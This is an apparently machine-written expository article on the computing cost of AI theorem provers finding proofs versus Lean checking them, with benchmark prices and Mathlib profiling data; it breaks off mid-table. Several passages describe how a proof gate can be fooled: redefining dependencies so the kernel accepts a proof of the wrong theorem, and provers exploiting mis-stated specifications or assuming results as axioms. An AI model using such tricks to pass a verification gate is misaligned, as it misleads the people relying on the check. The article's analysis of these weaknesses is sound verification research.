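# The cost of finding and of checking proofs in AI theorem provers

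## What happens when a proof is found, and when it is checked?

An AI theorem prover searches for mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. The checking is done by a proof assistant, a program in which people or machines write definitions and proofs in full formal detail. Most AI provers now use a proof assistant named Lean, and most of their proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath are older alternatives. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, drew wide notice in 2024 by solving olympiad problems. Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (2026) that an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with help from the company's model Claude. The Lean version of that proof is 17 million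 lines long.

Finding a proof with an AI theorem prover takes computing power, and so does checking it, which everyone who wants to rely on the proof must do. Most people expect checking to take far less, as with a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and seconds to check. This is roughly true of Lean proofs, but the reasons for expecting it are weaker than they look.

### From statement to verdict

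Take the fact that "p and q" implies "q and p". A Lean file might state and prove it like this:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line contains the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis h, which is a proof that both hold. The claim, q ∧ p, comes after the colon. Everything after `by` is the proof script, a series of tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of the proof. `constructor` splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The next line closes q with `h.2`, the second half of the hypothesis, and the last line closes p with `h.1`.

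Lean's language reference sets out the stages that follow. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. Then comes elaboration, in which Lean expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the writer left implicit. The product is a proof term, an explicit object in Lean's small core language:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
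```

In this language a proof is a function. This one takes p, q and h and returns a proof of q ∧ p, which `And.intro` builds from the two halves of h in reverse order. The term also includes the propositions that each part is about, so terms tend to be longer than the scripts that produce them.

The kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, receives the term and the statement, computes what the term proves, and compares the result with the statement. Since h proves p ∧ q, `And.right` extracts a proof of q and `And.left` a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins them into a proof of q ∧ p. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty tactic had left the halves in their original order, the kernel would have computed p ∧ q and rejected the term. The check does not depend on how the tactic found the term, which is why *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write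 their own checkers, calls tactics "untrusted code".

In this example the script and the term are about equally long, which is not typical. Lean's home page shows a proof of Euler's four-square identity (a product of two sums of four squares is again a sum of four squares) whose whole script is the word `grind`. During elaboration, `grind` runs a search that must produce a term with the steps filled in. So running a script can involve some proof search, and how the time is divided between elaboration and the kernel depends on the script.

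"Checking a proof" can mean several jobs that take different amounts of computation. Building the file from source runs both the tactics and the kernel. Replay runs only the kernel, on finished proof terms; lean4checker does this with the compiled files in which Lean stores accepted results. A user can also export the terms to an independent checker, a separately written kernel, and then doesn't need to trust the rest of Lean. When checking a new proof, Lean normally loads the Mathlib library's stored results without checking them again, so the computation for a typical check doesn't include checking Mathlib.

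A kernel will also accept a sound proof of the wrong theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how an adversary could change the meaning of a familiar statement by redefining something deep in the proof's dependencies, where a referee is unlikely to look. To guard against this, a strict check also confirms that the theorem is the one asked for, and that the proof has no gaps and uses only permitted axioms.

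### How a prover arrives at a script

In the simplest kind of prover, a language model reads the statement and writes a complete proof script, which Lean then runs and either passes or fails. The model gets no feedback from Lean while it writes, so it has to keep track of the open goals itself. Its operators compensate by sampling many scripts per problem. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites one such system, Goedel-Prover-V2, which proves 88.1% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem.

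AlphaProof instead searches tactic by tactic, as does NanoProof, a small open system that Kripner and Straka built along the same lines. At each point the prover reads the list of open goals from Lean, a neural network proposes some tactics, and Lean executes them immediately. The prover discards the tactics that fail and continues from the goals produced by those that succeed, so the search forms a tree. In the example above, `constructor` would produce two branches, one for q and one for p, which the prover can work on separately. The prover proves a goal by finding one tactic for which it can prove every resulting goal. The network also estimates how deep the rest of the proof will be, and the prover uses this estimate to favour branches that look short. The search still wastes a lot of effort. In one representative run of NanoProof, for example, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led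 back to a goal already on the same path.

The remaining kind of prover is the agent, a general language model that edits a Lean file much as a programmer would. It writes a draft, compiles it, reads Lean's error messages, repairs the broken part and compiles again, often after splitting a hard theorem into lemmas. Kripner and Straka count these agents and the whole-proof systems among the strongest provers now available.

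All of these designs run Lean during the search. A prover that samples 32 scripts may run Lean 32 times, and a tree search runs it for every tactic it tries. Finding a proof therefore includes many small checks, mostly of attempts that fail, and in these systems it must take more computation than one final check of a similar script. The final check is still needed. Kripner and Straka came across invalid proofs that Lean's interactive interface had accepted, and they verified every proof that NanoProof found a second time, as standalone Lean code.

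### Why finding should cost more than checking

There is also a theoretical reason, older than any of these systems, to expect finding a proof to take more work than checking it. In a simple proof system, a proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. If every line names its rule and the lines it draws on, a checker can go down the list once and compare symbols, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A blind search has to go through the possible strings of symbols, and an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 strings of length 100.

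In a letter of 20 March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula F has a proof of n symbols. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the machine needs on the hardest F. If φ(n) grew only like n or n², machines could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem". Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart notes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's question can count as the first formulation of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

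In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even for propositional logic. The problem is in NP because a proof can be checked quickly. It is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them. The result assumes that n is written in unary, as a row of n marks. In binary, thirty digits are enough to set a limit of a billion symbols, and reading a proof that long would take far longer than any reasonable multiple of the question's length.

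Mathematicians have proved much less about how long search must take. Gödel stated, and Buss proved, that the search time φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n. But checking a proof of n symbols also takes time proportional to n, so the proven minimum for search is no higher than the time needed for a check. Any stronger lower bound rests on the belief that P and NP differ. That question was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow surveyed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow also warned against assuming that the answer would show how hard search is in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while solvers and neural networks still cope well with the cases people care about. The second is possible because NP-completeness concerns the worst formula of each length,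 which mathematicians seldom ask about.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the gain does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT often adds too many variables. It does allow a slightly faster simulation of computations that guess an answer and then verify it, including proof search. Enumeration is therefore no longer asymptotically the best known method for a system whose proofs a multitape Turing machine can check in linear time. However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*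 that even the better version of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer. Szeider also read the formal statement behind OpenAI's Lean proof, a check that no kernel performs, and found it correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, argues informally against Gödel's optimism. He reasons that mathematics is inherently hard for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty takes the form "does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" for moderate n, so nobody can answer such questions quickly and reliably. AI results from the past year have cast doubt on the first premise. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that less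 than five years earlier he failed to imagine that AI models would find the proofs themselves. Successes on chosen problems, whose cost has to be measured, are still compatible with Buss's conclusion, which concerns a method that would work reliably on all problems.

These bounds on the computation needed to check a proof depend on the proof's length, but they don't limit how long proofs can be. No computable bound on the length of the shortest proof can hold for all theorems. If there were one, a program could decide whether any formula is a theorem by computing the bound and checking whether any string up to that length is a proof of the formula. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for first-order logic.

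A short statement can require a very long proof. One example is the claim that a theory of arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols. Buss reports a result of the logician Pavel Pudlák that, under a suitable formalization, any proof of this claim within the theory itself needs at least on the order of n/(log n)² symbols. For n = 2^100, which takes about a hundred binary digits to write, that is about 10^26 symbols, up to a constant factor. Proofs can be much shorter in a stronger theory. Gödel stated in 1936, and others later proved, that moving from one order of arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can express. Logicians constructed these extreme cases for the purpose, and ordinary mathematics may never come near them, but they show that checking a proof can take very long even when the time is linear in the proof's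 length.

In Lean, the length of a proof does not always limit how long it takes to check, because the kernel can compute. The statement 10 * 10 = 100 has the one-word proof `rfl`, meaning that both sides evaluate to the same thing, and the checker does the evaluating. A similar proof of a harder calculation is just as short but takes longer to check. According to Lean's language reference, the type checker can even be made to run forever, though as far as Lean's developers know this has happened only with code crafted to cause it. In practice, users encounter checks that are merely very slow, but they cannot tell these from checks that will never finish. Most systems therefore set a timeout, a limit in seconds or in counted work after which they abandon the check.

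### Gates, and the units of cost

A gate is a rule that lets an AI's output through only if an accompanying proof passes a check. For instance, a company might run an AI-written program only after Lean has accepted a proof that the program meets its specification.

Whoever accepts or rejects submissions must check every one, including the bad ones, while the prover's owner supplies the computing power for the search. If a check takes a millionth of the computing power of a search, a modest computer can screen submissions from a very large prover, and several parties who distrust one another can each repeat the check. If checking takes nearly as much computing power as searching, whoever runs the checks needs almost as much as the prover's owner and will be tempted to cut them short.

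*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a website, launched publicly in November 2026, where AI agents work on P versus NP and a claim counts only after it passes Lean. After about twenty hours, 5,369 agent sessions had produced 457 checked lemmas, or roughly one for every twelve sessions. Lean can keep out false lemmas but does not test whether true ones are useful, and Maier saw nothing in these numbers to suggest that the problem was any closer to an answer.

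The sources use several units for the work of finding and checking proofs. Makers of large provers tend to report TPU-days (one of Google's AI chips working for a day). Checking runs on ordinary processors, so they measure it in core-hours (one processor core working for an hour) or thread-hours (one of a core's threads working for an hour). For commercial systems, the only figure is often a price in dollars per problem.

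No exact rate converts one of these measures into another. An AI chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than a processor core but is poorly suited to running Lean, and many provers need both. NanoProof's training used eight graphics processors for the network and two ordinary computing nodes for Lean. Dollar prices include the seller's margin and change from month to month. The total also depends on what is counted. Kripner and Straka converted other teams' hardware reports into arithmetic operations, estimated the figure where a team had disclosed nothing, and cautioned that the provers differ in Lean version, number of attempts and search budget. They also point out that the budgets reported for one family of provers, those fine-tuned from an existing language model, leave out the training of that model, which alone took about a thousand times as much computing as all of NanoProof.

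## How much computing do AI provers spend to find a proof?

The cost of finding a proof depends mostly on how hard the theorem is for the prover, and it can vary several hundred thousandfold within a single system. AlphaProof has the clearest record of this. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on olympiad problems with four different budgets per problem and counted the share it proved:

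| Computing per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

The largest computing budget is 360,000 times the smallest. In algebra, moving from the smallest to the largest raises the success rate by 28 percentage points, or about five points for every tenfold increase in computing. In combinatorics, a tenfold increase adds less than two points.

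Many of the proofs take little computing, and the rest take an enormous amount. Suppose AlphaProof works on 100 algebra problems of this kind. Spending two TPU-minutes on each yields about 45 proofs, or one for every four or five TPU-minutes, including time spent on failed attempts. After 50 TPU-days on each, about 32 problems remain unproved. Spending another 450 TPU-days on each of those would yield about five more proofs, at roughly 3,000 TPU-days per proof.

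The two smaller budgets cover only tree search with a fixed neural network. The two larger ones also cover test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof trains itself on the problem it is trying to solve. The system generates up to millions of variants of the problem and searches for proofs of those as well. Lean checks the results, and the network trains on the proofs that pass. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, each variant starts with a small search budget, which doubles after each failure, and a quarter of the training examples come from older data, presumably so that the network keeps its general skills. As the network improves on the variants, it also becomes more likely to solve the original problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry with several days of computing. A network that has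 adapted to one problem probably helps little with the next, so this training counts as part of the search and has to be repeated for each hard problem.

None of the four budgets includes AlphaProof's general training. Its three-billion-parameter network first learned from 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or symbols), then from 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. In the main phase, it attempted millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. This reportedly took about 80,000 TPU-days, as much computing as AlphaProof would use on 160 problems at the largest budget. Training can take far less computing if one accepts a weaker prover. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, and it proves 50.8% of MiniF2F's test problems within 16 attempts. Two earlier provers of the same design did worse, although HyperTree Proof Search used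 roughly 90 times as much computing as NanoProof and ABEL roughly 7 times as much.

### Sampling whole proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading open model of 2025, samples complete proof scripts. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the largest version on MiniF2F in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. It solved 61.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. Each attempt averaged about 6,750 tokens, so 8,192 attempts at one problem use about 55 million tokens.

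The gains from more attempts shrink because the easy problems are solved early, and further sampling goes to problems for which each attempt has a tiny chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1/2, ten attempts are almost certain to be enough, but for p = 1/10,000, there is still a 44% chance that 8,192 attempts all fail. Because the attempts are independent, the model can't learn from its earlier failures.

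Longer reasoning was a better use of tokens than more attempts. When Ren and colleagues ran the model without written reasoning, the average attempt fell to 762 tokens, and the model solved 78.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts. With reasoning, it solved more of them with 32 attempts and about a thirtieth of the total tokens.

Neither method solved many of the problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam, a North American university competition. The reasoning version solved 22 of the 658 problems then in the benchmark with 32 attempts per problem, and 49 with 1,024.

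### Prices on PutnamBench

By November 2026, several systems could solve all or nearly all of PutnamBench, which had grown to 672 problems. Most of these systems are agents, and their makers report the cost in dollars per problem. Most of the prices below come from a comparison in *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), and those for h1 come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026).

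| System | Solved | Price per problem | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUREKA | 99.7% | $0.17 | its makers |
| NEAR AI | 100% | $0.17 | its makers, at earlier token prices |
| Forall | 100% | $3.52 | its makers |
| Midas Prover | 100% | $6.17 | its makers |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | $9.17 | its makers |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, extra attempts | 100% | $17.86 | its makers, partly estimated |
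| Humanfia | 100% | $44.50 | its makers |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $74 | its makers |
| Hilbert | 69% | $244 | third-party estimate |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 86.5% | $300 | third-party estimate |

The two highest prices are also the least reliable. They are estimates by the teams behind two rival provers, Goedel-Architect and Leanstral, for systems whose makers had given no price. Hilbert's makers did not track the computing used for their best result, and the $244 estimate seems to rest on a separate run that, according to Moalla and colleagues, solved only 55.9% of the problems. For Seed-Prover, *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives a different estimate, $168, based on a reported budget of ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem, which works out at 70 cents an hour. At $1.25 an hour the same ten days would cost $300, so the two estimates may differ only in the hourly price they assume for the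 chip.

EUREKA, one of the cheaper provers, is a public proving service that runs an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on university computers. Ganguly and colleagues paid nothing for the tokens and priced them at DeepSeek's off-peak list rates. At those rates, NEAR AI's 17 cents becomes 49 cents for the same work, so a threefold difference between two prices may reflect only the token rates used. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step, and sellers steeply discount the part that the model has already processed, called cached input. Cached input made up 97% of the tokens in EUREKA's successful searches, and a tenfold increase in its rate would raise EUREKA's price to 45 cents.

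That can't account for the 440-fold difference between EUREKA and Aleph Prover, or for how fast prices have fallen. h1 is a simple program that keeps one language model working on a Lean file until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. With the slightly older DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 89% of PutnamBench at an estimated $1.08 per problem. EUREKA solved more for less than a sixth of that, even though Ganguly and colleagues assumed a price per output token twice as high as Moalla and colleagues had. The saving must come from a better model or from better tools around it, and the published figures do not separate the two.

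A few problems also cost far more than the average. EUREKA's median cost for a solved problem was eight cents, but one problem in a hundred cost at least 18 times as much. h1 with GPT-5.5 solved 670 problems in its main run, which cost about $6,200. After PutnamBench's maintainers corrected the statement of one of the two remaining problems, Moalla and colleagues ran eight more attempts on each. They estimate that these attempts cost $5,839, nearly as much as the main run.

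The reported cost also depends on whether a team counts failed runs. Ganguly and colleagues count every run, including those on problems that EUREKA never solved. Over the eight benchmarks they used, 58% of the money went to runs that ended in a proof, 15% to earlier failures on problems that EUREKA later solved, and 27% to problems that stayed unsolved. Aleph Prover's earlier figures covered only the problems it solved, and its $74 figure leaves out attempts made before faulty statements were corrected.

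A gate would mostly deal with proofs about programs, which are also cheap to find. EUREKA proved 188 of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark that supplies programs with their specifications, at an average of under six cents a task. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in another such benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. At these prices, the cost of a check starts to matter. A one-cent check would cost about 1/7,400 of Aleph Prover's price for a Putnam problem but 6% of EUREKA's.

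### Research problems

Nobody knows beforehand whether an AI prover can solve an open problem, and most of the money goes to searches that fail. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's 2026 system for such problems, runs a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop with Lean. Its fuller versions can also hand smaller goals to AlphaProof. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each attempt, successful or not, then at $300 an attempt each solution cost about $12,000, because the system attempted about 39 problems for each one it solved.

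A test in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a similar figure. It used 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance, and each model had a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none, so a solution cost roughly $10,000 even with the best model. Additional attempts solved a few more problems, and four of the solutions cost more than $300 each.

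Open questions that have attracted less attention can be much cheaper to settle. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains many patterns that contributors have noticed but never proved. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on 492 of these conjectures, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, at an average of $10 per success. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9% of the same conjectures at a similar average, by its makers' rough estimate. Both averages leave out the cost of failed attempts. If every failed attempt by Claude used up its $50, the total cost was about $127 per settled conjecture.

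Problems with known solutions allow a fairer comparison of systems, because a failure is then more likely to reflect the prover's limits than the problem's difficulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents Google DeepMind's collection of research statements in Lean, which includes a fixed set of 100 that mathematicians have already settled, some of them elementary. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66, with a limit of $100 per problem. AlphaProof alone, without test-time training, proved 43% with 1,000 search steps per problem and 49% with 16,000. h1 also proved 66, with a limit of $25 when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro and below $9 when it used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

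Moalla and colleagues also measured how h1's success on Erdős problems grows with spending. They used six of the nine problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, all with separate results published by DeepMind, and ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each. On five of the six, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus reached 76% at $317. Its simplest version, a plain loop much like h1, reached 75% at $191 by running three attempts in parallel.

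All 16 of h1's attempts at the sixth problem, Erdős 125, ended in Lean timeouts, whereas the full AlphaProof Nexus solved it in half of its attempts. A search can thus end because Lean takes too long to run, even when there is money left in the budget.

The $121 is again an average over successful attempts. Including the cost of failed attempts raises it only to $138, because most attempts on these five problems succeed. But Moalla and colleagues chose problems that another system had already solved, so their curves show the cost of proofs known to be within reach. When they ran h1 on 236 open targets from *Formal Conjectures*, it settled eight.

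They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones. When the cost of failures was included, three parallel attempts needed $202 to match the success rate that one attempt reached at $138. Within a single attempt, the model can drop an approach and try another while keeping what it has learned, which DeepSeek-Prover-V2's separate samples could not do. At larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. A new attempt can find a proof early by chance, and the first proof found stops all the other attempts.

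The cost of finding a proof also changes as new models come out. Eleven failed attempts by h1 to prove one theorem in group theory cost $6,000 and took 255 hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved the same theorem in a run that cost an average of $26 per solved problem.

Turning an existing proof on paper into Lean can cost more than an attempt at an open problem, probably because research papers are long and use mathematics that Mathlib lacks. The agents in *Beyond the Library* formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, for between $438 and $4,527 per paper at list prices. The most expensive paper was about a method for learning mixtures of two bell curves, and the cheapest was a recent OpenAI proof about covering the edges of a graph with cycles. In four of the seven cases, the agents took one or more earlier results as axioms without proving them. In a fifth, they assumed one of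 the paper's own lemmas because its published proof was not valid as written.

The largest search with published details is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the three-dimensional equations with an outside force can break down in finite time. The proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of this Millennium Prize problem. Moalla and colleagues, citing OpenAI's account, report that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. The longest successful attempt by h1 took 95 hours. Agents may sit idle or run on models with very different prices, so these hours can't be reliably converted into dollars.

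### What the prices leave out

The price of computing may be far from what it costs to supply. The agents in *Beyond the Library* ran on an ordinary Claude subscription and used about $150 of it on a random sample of 32 PutnamBench problems, or less than $5 per problem. The same tokens would have cost $939 at the metered rate, or about $29 per problem. For the seven research papers, the team paid about $1,200 for work with a list price of $13,681. Neither the subscription price nor the list price measures how much electricity and chip time the seller used.

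Most prices also cover only the language model. Ganguly and colleagues count only tokens, although Lean took up 9% of EUREKA's running time and needs its own processors. They also leave out the cost of training DeepSeek's model, except for whatever share DeepSeek recovers through its token prices. Leaving out training is reasonable when estimating the cost of one more proof. It matters more in a comparison with AlphaProof, whose makers trained a network only to prove theorems and can spread the expense over far fewer users.

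The cost of human work is the hardest to estimate. Someone has to choose problems that suit the system and state them in Lean. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, validated the solutions and helped to write them up in ordinary language, according to his employer, Aarhus University. A token count would also leave out the hours of the mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

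Stating a problem correctly is slow work even for experts. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. When they audited their set of 100 settled problems after its release, they found at least 14 more. Such errors can make a search seem to need little computing. For example, h1 produced a short disproof of what was supposed to be a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about the shape of spheres, because the Lean statement lacked a hypothesis. Anyone who builds a gate must do the same work, since a new program seldom comes with a formal specification. The team that proved all of VeriContest for about a dollar a theorem does not yet know how far its result applies to its customers' code, for which people must write the specifications from scratch.

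## Where does the time go when Lean checks a proof?

When Lean checks a short proof with nothing already loaded, loading Mathlib often takes longer than the rest of the check. Once Mathlib is in memory, elaboration takes most of the time. The kernel, the one trusted stage, accounts for roughly 4% to 15% of the work when Lean checks Mathlib itself.

A check begins when the operating system launches Lean and Lean imports the libraries named at the top of the file. For machine-written proofs this usually means all of Mathlib. Lean then parses the text, which takes almost no time, and elaborates it.

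A large part of elaboration is working out what the notation means. If a script adds two vectors, Lean must find the definition of addition for that vector space and confirm that it obeys the expected laws. It does this by typeclass inference, a search through registered facts such as "every field is a ring". *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on maintaining the library, points out that Lean must try every possibility before this search fails, so failures can be slower than successes.

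Lean runs tactics and fills in missing arguments during elaboration, before the kernel starts. The kernel does neither, though it may have to unfold definitions to compare two expressions.

Replay is an optional last stage. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, it catches tactics that use low-level commands to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, as well as bugs in how Lean keeps those records.

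Papers about provers tend to report a single time for everything from loading imports to the kernel's check, because researchers usually check a script by compiling it. Some time limits also include proof search. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets one limit of 2,400 seconds for search and verification together. Readers can't work out the kernel's time from a combined figure like this.

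### Loading Mathlib

The clearest measurement of start-up time comes from *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026). AXLE is a cloud service from Axiom Math that checks and edits Lean proofs for other programs. The team randomly sampled 5,000 proofs that an older DeepSeek prover had written for competition problems and compiled them in three ways. The first method was to launch a new Lean process for each proof. The other two used AXLE and the Kimina Lean Server, which both keep Mathlib loaded between proofs. All three ran on the same type of rented machine, with eight virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, and processed eight proofs at a time.

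| Setup | Median | Slowest tenth took at least | Average | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process each time | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 7.8 s | 1.03 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 3.8 s | 2.09 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 3.8 s | 2.13 |

The averages here were calculated from the total running times in the paper. The three setups gave the same result for every proof: 4,708 passed, 287 failed and five reached the 150-second time limit.

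Compared with AXLE, starting Lean afresh adds about four seconds to the median, average and 90th-percentile check times, as a fixed delay would. This delay makes up about 80% of the median check time but only half of the average, because a minority of slow proofs take up much of the total. The five proofs that timed out, one in a thousand, used about 4% of AXLE's processing time. Keeping Mathlib loaded therefore makes the median check five to seven times faster but only doubles the number of proofs checked per hour, which is the relevant figure for anyone renting processors by the hour.

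AXLE's median time is 0.3 seconds longer than Kimina's because AXLE runs each request in its own sandboxed process, while Kimina reuses long-running processes. Sandboxing prevents a proof that crashes Lean or changes its settings from affecting the next one.

Check times also depend on how busy the machine is. When Xin and colleagues gave AXLE one proof at a time, the median check time was 0.96 seconds, only slightly lower than with eight at a time. With 16, the median rose to 4.68 seconds, and the machine checked no more proofs per second than with eight. A published check time is hard to interpret without the number of checks running at once.

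Loading Mathlib took even longer in Lean 3. *Are We Fast Yet* (Ullrich, 2024) reports a load time of 10.6 seconds in Lean 3 and 1.5 seconds in Lean 4. Lean 3 had to rebuild the contents of its stored files in memory, whereas Lean 4 stores the data in the form it will have in memory, so the operating system can map the files directly. This change increased their size on disk from 436 MB to 3.1 GB. Loading took four seconds in the AXLE test, longer than Ullrich's 1.5, probably because Mathlib had grown by 2026 and eight processes were competing for the same machine.

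### Elaboration against the kernel

Lean has a profiler that lists how long each step of a proof took. In one user's profile of a proof in linear algebra, these were the steps that took long enough to be listed:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| `refine`, which supplies part of the proof | 0.58 s |
| First rewrite | 2.59 s |
| Second rewrite | 2.68 s |
| `exact`, which closes the goal | 2.81 s |
| Nine typeclass searches | 3.08 s in total |
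| Kernel | 0.13 s |

The profiler counts time only towards the innermost operation (Gerbscheid and Ullrich, 2024). Time spent on a typeclass search inside a rewrite counts towards typeclass inference, not the rewrite, so the rows can be added without counting any time twice. Elaboration took at least 11.7 seconds, about 90 times as long as the kernel took.

Rewrites show where such a difference comes from. A rewrite replaces one side of an equation with the other somewhere in the goal. Lean has to find a part of the goal that matches the equation, fill in the equation's variables, and confirm that the result still makes sense. The finished proof term already specifies the equation, the values and the place, so the kernel only has to confirm that they fit.

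In *Unaccounted for time when profiling a tactic*, Keizer (2024) profiled a theorem that took about 7.5 seconds, of which the tactic under study accounted for only 3.5. The tactic generated rather large proofs, so Keizer suspected that the kernel, along with Lean's style checks, was using the other four seconds. Turning both off made practically no difference. In *Time spent on checking proof terms* (Ho and Carneiro, 2024), a user accustomed to long waits at the end of proofs in Coq asked why Lean had none. Mario Carneiro, who has written a Lean kernel, replied that Lean's kernel does recheck the whole proof but is "usually not a bottleneck".

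Profiles of the whole library point the same way. In January 2024, Ullrich divided up the time that Lean spent building Mathlib:

| Work | Share of build time |
|---|---|
| Typeclass inference | 45% |
| Tactics other than the simplifier | 16% |
| Running uncompiled tactic code, and other elaboration | 13% |
| The simplifier, `simp` | 11% |
| Import and compilation | 5% |
| Kernel | 4% |
| Parsing | 0.2% |

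The first four rows are nearly all elaboration and make up 85% of the total, about 21 times the kernel's share. Import is a small share here because Lean loads a file's dependencies once and then checks everything in the file. A prover that submits one short theorem at a time can't spread the loading time over a whole file in this way.

These shares had shifted by 2025, when `simp` took about 14% of the time and other tactics 7%, according to *Growing Mathlib*. One reorganisation of Mathlib's algebraic definitions cut typeclass inference by 20% and the whole build by 6%, which implies that inference was still taking around 30% of the time. Another reduced the number of processor instructions in a build by 19%. The same proof script can therefore take more or less time to elaborate when Mathlib changes.

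Whole-library profiles can also overstate how long a user waits, because they add up time from files that Lean processes simultaneously. Murrills and Mennicken (2026), in *radar*, discuss a benchmark in which Lean spent about three hours, summed across files, running uncompiled code during a 13-minute build. A new style check added 7% to those three hours but only 0.7% to the time a user would wait.

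### Rechecking all of Mathlib

Comparing a full build with a replay gives a second estimate of the kernel's share. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that building Mathlib's more than 9,000 files took nine and a half minutes on an AMD EPYC 9455 server processor, with an average of 23 threads busy. The build therefore used about 3.6 thread-hours, including both elaboration and kernel checking.

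For the kernel alone, the best figures come from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark that runs independent checkers and Lean's own kernel on the same exported proofs. Its largest test is the whole of Mathlib, a file of 5.9 GB and 112 million lines. In late November 2026, 25 of the 36 checkers accepted the file. The rest declined it, crashed, ran out of time or wrongly rejected it. These are some of the results from Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*:

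| Checker | Written in | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
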